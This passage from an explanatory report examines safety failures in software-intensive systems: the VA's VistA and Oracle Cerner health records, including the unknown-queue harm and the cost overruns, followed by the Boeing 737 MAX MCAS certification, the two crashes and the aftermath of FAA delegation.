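Its best-known safety feature came from a nurse at the VA hospital in Topeka, Kansas, who had watched a car-rental firm scan returned cars. The department extended the idea to all its hospitals around 2000:

1. A nurse scans the bar code on the patient's wristband, and the screen lists the drugs that are due.
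2. The nurse scans the drug.
3. The software compares the patient, drug, dose and time with the doctor's order, and warns the nurse if they do not match.
4. It records when the patient received the drug.

Staff reported in 2002 that medication errors at Topeka had fallen by 86 percent between 1993 and 2001, but this was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, made by people close to the project. Emily Patterson and colleagues published a more cautious study the same year, after watching nurses use the system in VA hospitals. They found that the software confused nurses by removing overdue drugs from the screen, and that at busy times some nurses typed in a patient's number instead of scanning the wristband. The check still caught many errors, but it also made new kinds of error possible.

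Evidence on overall care is also favourable. Steven Asch and colleagues found in 2004 that VA patients received 67 percent of the care that guidelines recommended, against 51 percent in a national sample. VistA cannot explain the whole difference, because the department had also reorganised its hospitals in the 1990s and begun holding managers to measured targets. The gap was widest in the areas of care that the department measured.

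### VistA's own failures

On August 31, 2007, VistA went down for about nine hours at 17 medical facilities, mostly in northern California, and staff had to work on paper. The department had moved the facilities' systems into a regional data centre, where someone had changed a network setting without following the change procedure. A doctor in charge of clinical computing there told Congress that the department had never faced a greater technological threat to patient safety.

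After a software update in August 2008, clinicians who moved from one patient's record to another sometimes saw the first patient's information under the second patient's name. The update also made orders to stop intravenous drugs hard to see, so some drips ran too long. The Associated Press reported in January 2009 that the faults had lasted until December and that the department knew of nine patients who had received wrong or prolonged doses, some of them of heparin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in excess. The department said that no one had been harmed, but it had not told the patients. Its own programmers had made the mistakes, which were of a kind that changes to working software can easily introduce.

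Letting each hospital customise VistA also caused problems. Leveson and Powell (2025), in *Challenges in Deploying the Oracle Cerner EHR and Potential Paths Forward*, count about 130 clinical versions. A correction that works in one may not work in another, and records do not move easily between them. Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25, and Stephen Powell, of the firm Synensys, nevertheless describe VistA as state-of-the-art for its time.

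The department tried three times to modernise VistA and abandoned each attempt. Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, lists them as HealtheVet, a joint system with the Pentagon called iEHR, and VistA Evolution, and blames poor planning, high costs and missing features. Carol Harris directs technology audits at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The iEHR project ran from 2011 to 2013 and had an estimated cost of $29 billion. The department had been good at developing software in small steps alongside its users but, like Kennedy Space Center with its launch software, was bad at replacing a large working system in one planned project.

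### Why the department chose Cerner

The Pentagon had picked Cerner's product in 2015. In June 2017 David Shulkin, then VA secretary, announced that the VA would adopt the same one. A memorandum from the VA's Office of Inspector General, VA OIG (2024), describes this decision as a required first step towards a contract. The VA did not hold an open competition, mainly because service members become veterans and a single system would keep their records in one place. Leveson and Powell add that Congress and the White House were pressing agencies to buy technology from industry.

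The department signed a ten-year contract with Cerner in May 2018, worth up to $10 billion. Cerner would provide the software, run it on its own computers and install it in the hospitals. The department would adapt it through 18 councils of experts from its own staff and Cerner. In the terms used for the earlier cases, this was a bought product with some contracted development.

The department also bought the product knowing that it did not fully comply with federal rules on access for people with disabilities. Will (2026) reports in *VA secretary* that the current secretary, Doug Collins, has acknowledged that the department knew this in 2018.

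Spokane, Washington, became the first site on October 24, 2020.

### The unknown queue

Staff at Spokane soon discovered that some of their orders were disappearing. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022) explains how:

1. A doctor wrote an order, for a follow-up appointment for example, and chose a location from a drop-down list.
2. The list showed every location in the facility, including those that the software had not matched to that kind of order.
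3. If the doctor chose an unmatched location, the software accepted the order anyway and displayed it as complete.
4. It could not deliver the order, so it placed it in a holding list, the "unknown queue".
5. Neither the doctor nor the clinic received a warning, and the hospital's staff could not open the list.
6. The patient waited for an appointment that nobody had scheduled.

A radiology technician reported the problem on October 28, four days after the system went live, because patients were asking about scans that had not been arranged. The next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 the total was more than 11,000, including 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

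VA clinicians then reviewed 1,286 of the orders and found that 149, about one in nine, had led to harm. The rate may be different for the rest, since most of the lost orders were for X-rays and other scans.

| Harm | Events | What the grade means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Lasting damage, surgery or a hospital stay | A homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a follow-up with his psychiatrist. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand, and a hospital admitted him |
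| Moderate | 52 | A longer stay or a higher level of care | A patient with swollen legs did not get compression stockings and needed urgent care |
| Minor | 95 | No injury and no extra care | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment |

The third example shows how serious a case labeled "minor" can be. Inspectors found in that patient's record that a doctor had since diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes.

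Cerner could have prevented most of this by removing the unmatched locations from the list, which it did not do until September 2021. It added a warning for doctors in February 2022, 16 months after the first complaint, and VA staff could not see the queue themselves until March. In the meantime, Cerner sent the hospital a daily list, and staff cancelled and re-entered every order by hand. The fault burdened VA's employees and patients rather than Cerner, and the clinical review and follow-up work took staff roughly 1,050 hours.

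When a doctor entered an invalid order in VistA, the older, government-written system, it displayed an alert and would not let the doctor sign. This is the most direct comparison between the two systems because it concerns the same error by the same kind of user, and in this case VistA was safer.

### Who knew about the queue

Cerner's customers had been discussing the queue on a company help forum since at least 2014, and a Cerner manager told inspectors that every client had it. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before Spokane went live. After they circulated a draft of their findings, Cerner produced a document saying that a VA official had approved the queue in January 2020. The official denied having heard of the queue, and the department's project office could not supply the email that Cerner's document relied on.

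Cerner and the project office said that the queue was a function, not a coding error. The inspectors accepted this and changed their wording from "dysfunction" to "element". The software did what its designers intended, so it would have passed verification. Nobody had validated it by checking whether a hospital would be safe with orders piling up where staff could not see them.

The department's deputy secretary agreed to both of the inspectors' recommendations but disputed much of the report. He wrote that Cerner and VA had discussed the queue's purpose, that human error was the main reason for unfilled orders, that later measures had been very effective, and that the count should not include the radiology orders. The inspectors replied that the software itself had led doctors to believe their orders had gone through. They kept the radiology orders in the count because staff had to deal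 with each one.

The inspectors also checked the claim that the problem was over. On June 23, 2022, the head of the project office told them that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had found 522 that morning. Two months earlier, the same official had told Congress that there was no evidence the system had harmed any patient, although VA staff had sent the project office details of the harm in December 2021.

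One recommendation was that the deputy secretary review why Cerner had not informed VA. VA had defended Cerner against VA's own inspectors, and VA OIG lists the recommendation as closed in September 2022 and not implemented.

### Drug records and outages

The new system also sent wrong information to hospitals that did not use it. VA hospitals share a central store of patients' prescriptions and allergies, in which each drug has a code number. A programming error by Oracle attached the wrong codes to some of the data from the new sites. If one of those patients then visited a VistA hospital, its software checked new prescriptions for dangerous combinations against a faulty list. Shane (2024), in *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA's health records system*, reported that the medication records of nearly 250,000 patients might contain mistakes. Like the faults in Starliner and the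 Shuttle, this one arose where two systems met, and the people at risk included veterans whose local hospital had never used the Oracle system.

After the department halted the rollout, Oracle Cerner audited the product's clinical data dictionary, which determines how the software groups test results and other entries, and found structural errors in 39 percent of it. Leveson and Powell warn that such errors can hide data or display it wrongly. Oracle has been repairing the dictionary, and the error rate appears to be falling, but Leveson and Powell's 2025 review found that new faulty codes were still appearing.

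The system also repeatedly failed or slowed down. VA OIG's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System* counts hundreds of major performance incidents at the first five hospitals. Neither VA nor Oracle had adequate controls to prevent software changes from causing these incidents. Hospitals lacked standard procedures and suitable backup equipment for working without the system, and VA had no formal way to link a delay in a patient's care to the incident that caused it.

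The auditors traced these weaknesses to the 2018 contract, which set too few enforceable requirements for how quickly Oracle had to report and fix incidents. It also gave the department no live data on how the system was running, so the department relied on Oracle for that information. In May 2023 the department renegotiated the contract, replacing a five-year renewal with five one-year terms and strengthening some of the requirements, though the auditors thought it could have gone further.

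VA has carried out five of the auditors' nine recommendations. Most of those five concern its own hospitals, such as one to train clinicians to work during an outage. The other four are still open, and all concern what VA can demand of Oracle: real-time data, a way to verify the credits Oracle owes when it misses its targets, measures of how fast it responds, and proper reports after each incident.

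Oracle was more positive. In a statement to the Senate, Mike Sicilia, then an executive vice president and now co-chief executive, said the company had made "significant progress on many critical issues" since buying Cerner nine months earlier (Sicilia, 2023). The department stopped the rollout the following month.

### Product, transition and management

Not all of this was Oracle's fault, and some of it would have happened with any product. The faults fall roughly into three groups:

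| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| The product | Accepting orders it could not deliver; a faulty data dictionary; weak control of changes; screens that invited mistakes |
| The move from VistA | More than 2,000 radiology orders lost after staff re-entered them by hand; wrong drug codes sent to VistA hospitals; poor-quality data carried over from the old records |
| The department's management | Vague and conflicting goals; weak contract terms; inadequate training and risk assessment; rollout to more hospitals with known hazards |

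The queue belongs in all three because Cerner designed it, the transfer of old orders initially filled it, and the department did not ask what would happen to an order with the wrong location.

Leveson and Powell criticize the product most harshly but also blame the department's leaders. The leaders had moved control of the purchase to the department's headquarters from the hospital service, which had expertise from decades of work with VistA, and had left quality, safety and usability to Cerner. In surveys during the rollout, 88 percent of users said the system made them less efficient, and 78 percent said it hampered good care. Leveson and Powell had only two months, could not interview staff at the first sites and relied heavily on inspectors' reports, which concentrate on problems, so their account probably understates what worked.

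The department had kept some of its knowledge, though. A VA technician noticed the missing scans, VA safety staff listed 60 hazards at Spokane, and VA clinicians measured the harm. The inspectors judged that without them the queue might never have been discovered. The department's leaders had this information by late 2021 and still installed the system at four more hospitals between March and June 2022.

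A VA spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *VA staff cite Oracle Health EHR glitches as expansion nears* blamed the trouble on mismanagement by President Biden's appointees. But the contract and the Spokane launch both date from President Trump's first term.

### The military's version of the same product

The Pentagon uses the same core software with different settings. It began installing the software at four sites in Washington State in 2017 and finished in March 2024, while VA's rollout was stalled at five hospitals. The military's completed rollout suggests that the product alone does not explain VA's trouble.

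In 2018 the Pentagon's independent test office judged the military's system neither effective nor suitable for use at the first sites, and the military delayed further installations until 2019 while it made changes. Unlike VA, the military had an outside tester whose findings could delay the rollout. VA had dropped its plan for an independent assessment in working hospitals. GAO asked VA in 2023 to restore the plan, but it had not done so by August 2026.

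The military's job was also smaller. Leveson and Powell count 171 medical centres in the veterans' system, while the military has 15 US medical centres and 51 hospitals. Telecare Aware, an opinionated trade blog, notes that the military mostly treats serving personnel, who need fewer kinds of care than veterans do. The queue was another difference, as it was not switched on in the shared federal version until May 2020, five months before Spokane went live. VA's inspectors alerted their Pentagon counterparts in case military patients were at risk.

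The two departments jointly run one hospital system, in North Chicago, and installed the product there in March 2024 as an exception to VA's pause. VA and Oracle both cited the installation as a success before the House Subcommittee on Technology Modernization in December 2025. Neither is a neutral judge, and the site was easier than most because the military already had seven years' experience with the product. Still, GAO reported in 2025 that sites after the first had no critical or high-severity faults outstanding from testing, a clear improvement on Spokane. But test results do not measure harm to patients, and no independent assessment of the kind GAO asked for has covered North Chicago.

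### Thirteen hospitals in six months

During the pause, the department worked on improvements at the first five hospitals. Harris (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Modernization*, called them incremental and said much more remained to be done. The department resumed deployment in April 2026 at four Michigan hospitals at once. According to Healthcare Dive, Harris had told Congress that testing four sites together would take a "tremendous amount" of resources, but Oracle was confident that it could manage.

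By November the department had added 13 hospitals in six months, after adding only six between October 2020 and March 2024. It plans 26 more in 2027 and about 170 in total by 2031, so it would have to average around 31 a year after 2027. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony given to the Senate on November 18, 2026, provides the best outside view so far. Officials told the auditors that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their targets, which suggested that they could serve veterans about as well as before. The department had relied on standard procedures, whereas VistA grew through local variations.

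The auditors were less satisfied with the planning. The department had yet to fully carry out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations, down from 14 in August. It still had no complete schedule for the project and had not finished its survey of users in Michigan, so the evidence that the restart has gone well comes mainly from the department's own figures.

Collins told senators that the Michigan launch had gone "flawlessly", though Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026) reports that he also promised to go back and deal with problems at the first hospitals. After the last two launches of the year, in Anchorage and Cleveland, he said there had been "no problems at all". *Here’s how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) reports that his deputy, Paul Lawrence, called people with concerns about the Cleveland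 launch "luddites".

VA staff told *The Washington Post* before the restart that notes were disappearing, doses were wrong and the system had marked living patients as dead. Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health business, responded that the company was proud to help finish the project. Graham (2026), in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*, reported that in the autumn an association of VA physicians and dentists asked Congress to halt further installations until the existing sites had fixes and independent safety reviews.

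A former Oracle employee made a more specific accusation in November. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her allegation that Oracle laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. This is one person's account of a dispute with her former employer, but her claim about training is at least plausible, because in 2021 VA's inspectors found "significant deficiencies" in the training for the new system.

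A safety culture depends on what happens to people who report problems, and the record elsewhere is mixed too. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Michael Missal, the inspector general whose office had investigated the queue (Becker's Hospital Review, *Trump ousts VA watchdog who flagged EHR safety risks*). Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without a clear explanation, so the health records may have had nothing to do with it. Missal's former office still tracks whether the department carries out its recommendations.

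### The $27 billion ceiling

In August 2026 the department raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion. Estimates for the whole programme, which also includes building work, equipment and the department's own staff, have grown too:

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $16 billion | The original programme |
| 2022 | $49.8 billion | 13 years of installation and 15 of upkeep, in an outside study |
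| September 2025 | $37.2 billion | Installation to 2031, without about $11 billion for upkeep |
| November 2026 | $56.5 billion | The department's latest figure |

Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* that auditors have not been able to verify the last figure because they are still waiting for the supporting records.

According to the contracting documents, the causes were unexpected complexity, customisation for individual hospitals and the faster schedule. *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) reports that Sicilia told the Senate in 2022 that Oracle would pay any costs above the original ceiling for fixing "performance or workflow" problems. Members of both parties accused the company of breaking its word, and a House committee voted unanimously to subpoena Sicilia.

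Sicilia testified in November that the project's growth in scope justified the cost increase (Hughes, 2026, *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*). He also denied that Oracle's leaders had influenced the negotiations (Oliverio, 2026, *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies*). Both claims could be true if the extra money buys new work rather than repairs, but outsiders cannot tell without a breakdown of the cost. VA says it told Congress about the $37.2 billion estimate in September 2025, while Democratic committee staff say VA never explained the figure or mentioned that Oracle would get nearly $27 billion of it.

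Boeing had to pay for most of its overruns on Starliner, but VA gave Oracle a larger contract after years of trouble. One reason for the difference is that NASA had a second supplier and VA does not. The one-year terms VA won in 2023 give it a regular chance to leave Oracle, but threatening to leave gives it little leverage without another supplier. "I don't have an option," Collins said in November. "This is what we use now."

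In 2025, Leveson and Powell thought VA could still fix the product before installing it anywhere else, work with a firm on a new commercial one, or commission a system designed for veterans. They did not recommend that VA go back to writing its own software. Since then, the number of hospitals on Oracle's system has risen from six to 19, and each additional hospital makes all three options more expensive.

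## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The Department of Veterans Affairs could write safety terms into the contract when it bought its records system, but governments have no such contract with the makers of airliners. A private firm designs the aircraft and its software and sells the aircraft to airlines, but a regulator must certify it before it can carry passengers. In the United States the regulator is the FAA, which delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

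The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. Boeing set the requirements for MCAS, and its supplier Collins Aerospace wrote the code.

### From hazard class to software level

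An airliner's software goes through five steps:

1. The manufacturer lists what each system does and works out how badly a failure could end. Engineers call this a functional hazard assessment.
2. It gives each failure a hazard class. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the firm must develop any software involved.
3. Engineers write requirements and code, then test the code against the requirements.
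4. An FAA engineer, or a company employee acting for the FAA, finds that the evidence meets the rules.
5. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each new aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

The software levels come from DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA issued in 2011. The standard's objectives are tasks such as reviewing the code or testing it against a requirement.

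| Hazard class | Worst likely effect | Most often it may happen | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Once in 1 billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Deaths or serious injuries among a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope | Once in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | Once in 100,000 | C | 62 |
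| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for software as they can for a valve, so the standard specifies the development and testing work required. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the code at least once. At Level B, tests must also produce both outcomes of every decision in the code. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself, and someone other than the developer must check that 30 of the 71 objectives are met.

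DO-178C starts from the aircraft manufacturer's system requirements, so meeting it does not show that those requirements are safe. The software level also depends on the hazard class, which the manufacturer proposes, so if that class is too low, the level will be too.

### Boeing's 1,500 and the FAA's 45

US law lets the FAA delegate its findings to qualified private people. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported to FAA specialists. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which it created in 2005, it authorises a whole company, and the company chooses and manages the delegates. In 2012 a joint government and industry group advised the FAA to use the programme more, to manage its workload and keep up with new technology. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Transportation examined the programme (DOT OIG,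 2015) because Representative Peter DeFazio doubted that the FAA had enough staff to supervise it.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from NASA, its own staff and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reported that Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 staff. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Two technical staff covered each Boeing model, and some were new to the work. They also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing.

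The FAA let Boeing's delegates accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans at the start and handed over more as the work went on. It originally kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing certified the MAX as a changed version of the 737, which was first approved in 1967. The rules for changed aircraft let a manufacturer leave unaffected parts as they were. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which altered its handling. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

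Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which few airline pilots fly. It could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when the readings for both the angle of attack and the turning force were high. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. It extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. A slow approach to a stall involves no unusual turning force, so Boeing dropped the turning force condition. MCAS now depended on the angle of attack alone, and it took the reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

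The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this change through Boeing's documents. Boeing's analysis of possible failures covered Revision C of the requirements, in which MCAS operated only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds did not require a new analysis. Its engineers also didn't regard MCAS as novel, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker.

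### The four-second pilot

Boeing relied mainly on pilots to counter a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could easily handle. In ten seconds, it would reach the full 2.5 degrees.

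The review team found no study supporting the four-second figure. The guidance was written for test pilots who know which fault is coming, and experiments with ordinary pilots have found much longer delays. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

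Two further assumptions made the hazard look smaller:

- MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully undo each of them.
- Boeing did not analyse a single false sensor reading with all its consequences. It had already studied a worse case, in which one sensor failed and the other gave false readings, and had rated that catastrophic. But one false reading could also shake the pilots' control columns and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so a crew would have to notice MCAS in the middle of several alarms.

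Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. To show that the hazardous case was rare enough, it assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be manoeuvring that way. On that assumption, MCAS could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of once in 10 million hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that this was not the industry's usual method, and that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests.

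A higher software level would not have helped much, since more testing would only have confirmed that the code matched its requirements. The hazard class mattered because FAA guidance does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, it would have had to use the second sensor or find some other protection.

MCAS therefore worked as its designers had specified, like the GPS receiver in Afghanistan and the veterans' unknown queue. The House committee concluded, however, that MCAS violated Boeing's broader design requirements, including one that it should not interact badly with the way pilots fly. Nobody tested the finished system against that requirement with a realistic crew and a false sensor reading.

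### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a rebuilt angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

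A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died, as did a diver who later searched for the victims.

On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency order on how pilots should deal with a runaway stabiliser, but it did not mention MCAS. In December, according to the House committee, FAA analysts estimated that the flaw could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The FAA kept the MAX flying while Boeing worked on new software, relying on pilots to follow the procedure.

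Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Its left sensor failed shortly after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser as the procedure required, but they then had to turn it with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to move as the aircraft speeds up. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff with 157 people on board. Boeing's engineering simulator had not reproduced the force needed to turn the wheel.

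Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, but both captains and the Lion Air first officer each had more than 4,000. Three crews are known to have encountered the fault in service, and the only one that survived had an extra pilot in the cockpit.

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after many other countries had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two problems Boeing had to correct. MCAS now compares both sensors, shuts itself off if they disagree, and activates only once for each event.

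### What the FAA did not know

Some FAA staff knew more about MCAS than others, according to the inspector general's June 2020 timeline of the certification. Courthouse News reports that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the changes to MCAS, while the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the auditors that they did not. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing never submitted certification documents showing how much more strongly MCAS could push the nose down. FAA officials concentrated on what they considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear.

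The international team found the same fragmentation in the paperwork, where descriptions of MCAS were scattered among several documents. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, too late to influence the design.

Boeing also had a commercial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of older 737s to move to the MAX after a short computer course. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft, the House committee found. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now activated at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing did not tell the FAA officials who decided on training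 that MCAS had changed.

A separate fault was a true software error. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, about a fifth of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided the correction could wait until 2020, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing's delegates were supposed to catch such things on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House Transportation Committee obtained, 39 percent of the delegates who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it. The international team also found signs of undue pressure. Delegates had to try to settle difficult questions inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA, and had to give Boeing a summary of any conversation with the agency.

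DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that the FAA followed its established process but did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors found that the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA were not independent enough, and that the FAA had no system for focusing its oversight on the greatest risks. They made 14 recommendations.

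### The case for delegation

The main defence of delegation is that the FAA could not do the work itself. A manufacturer employs thousands of specialists who know the design in detail, and a regulator on government pay would struggle to recruit as many. According to a review of the FAA's certification work (FAA, 2015), the industry also grows and shrinks much faster than the agency can. Most aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

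The safety record also counts in favour of delegation. Airline accident rates fell for decades while American regulators relied on manufacturers' engineers. In the five years before the team's review, airliners had about one fatal crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years. Better engines, simulators and collision warnings account for much of the improvement. The record therefore shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safe.

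Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. DeFazio, by then the committee's chair, had commissioned it, and the majority's staff wrote it. In July 2020, two leading Republicans had argued that the FAA followed its process but that the process relied on assumptions the agency and Boeing now had to re-examine (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, 2020). The two parties largely agreed on the facts, but the majority thought the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

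It is hard to tell how much delegation contributed. An FAA engineer who had kept the review of the MCAS documents instead of delegating it would have read a safety analysis of the old, weaker version, because Boeing had not updated it. FAA staff who knew about the change did not stop it. But the international team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which is plausible. An engineer who regularly talked to the designers could have asked why a system on a passenger jet relied on one sensor, even without knowing about Revision D. The FAA had the legal power to ask, but too few of its staff knew enough to do so. NASA made a similar mistake with Boeing's Starliner in the same years.

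### The 2020 law and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with several changes that answer particular failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the individual delegates that a company chooses.
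- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.
- The FAA can impose larger fines on companies that put pressure on delegates.

Earlier penalties for such pressure had been small compared with Boeing's revenue, which averaged about $1.2 million every ten minutes in 2021. In February of that year, Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases of alleged pressure on delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

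There were also doubts about the FAA's own conduct. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported in December 2020 that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was reapproving MCAS. An earlier assumption about those reaction times had already proved wrong.

The law also required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. Their report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024, weeks after a plug covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The experts found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised its delegates so that their managers had fewer chances to interfere, but the experts thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The panel made 53 recommendations,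 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

The FAA had not solved its own problems either. In October 2024 DOT OIG (2024) made 16 recommendations about the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories. Gilbert (2024), in *DOT IG*, reports that FAA managers had started to widen the powers of Boeing's delegates without knowing that the agency was investigating allegations of pressure on those delegates.

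During certification, the FAA exempted the MAX from some modern rules on cockpit alerts, partly because Boeing argued that differences from older 737s could confuse pilots. The 2020 law set a deadline after which the FAA could not approve new models without a modern alerting system, but Congress lifted it in 2022 for the last MAX models. In return, Boeing had to add a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings, on both new aircraft and those already in service. The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which triggered those requirements across the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

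### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The charge did not cover the deaths in the crashes. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. In return, the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

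Boeing accepted legal responsibility for a deception involving two of its employees. Forkner, one of the two, was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Prosecutors never tried anyone for the decisions to rely on one sensor and to leave the safety analysis unrevised.

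The victims' families fought the agreement because the department had negotiated it without consulting them. Federal judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that relatives of those killed in the crashes counted as representatives of crime victims, but later held that he could not change the terms. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an effective anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December.

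The department signed a $1.1 billion agreement with Boeing in May 2025 and asked O'Connor to dismiss the case, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). He did so in November, although he said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeals court turned down the families' challenge in March 2026, ruling that it had no power to review the dismissal itself, and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

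Boeing lost far more commercially than it did in court. In January 2020 the company estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. A loss that large gives any manufacturer a strong reason to avoid crashes, but it came after 346 deaths, and the people who made the decisions in 2016 did not pay it.

### What the FAA has given back

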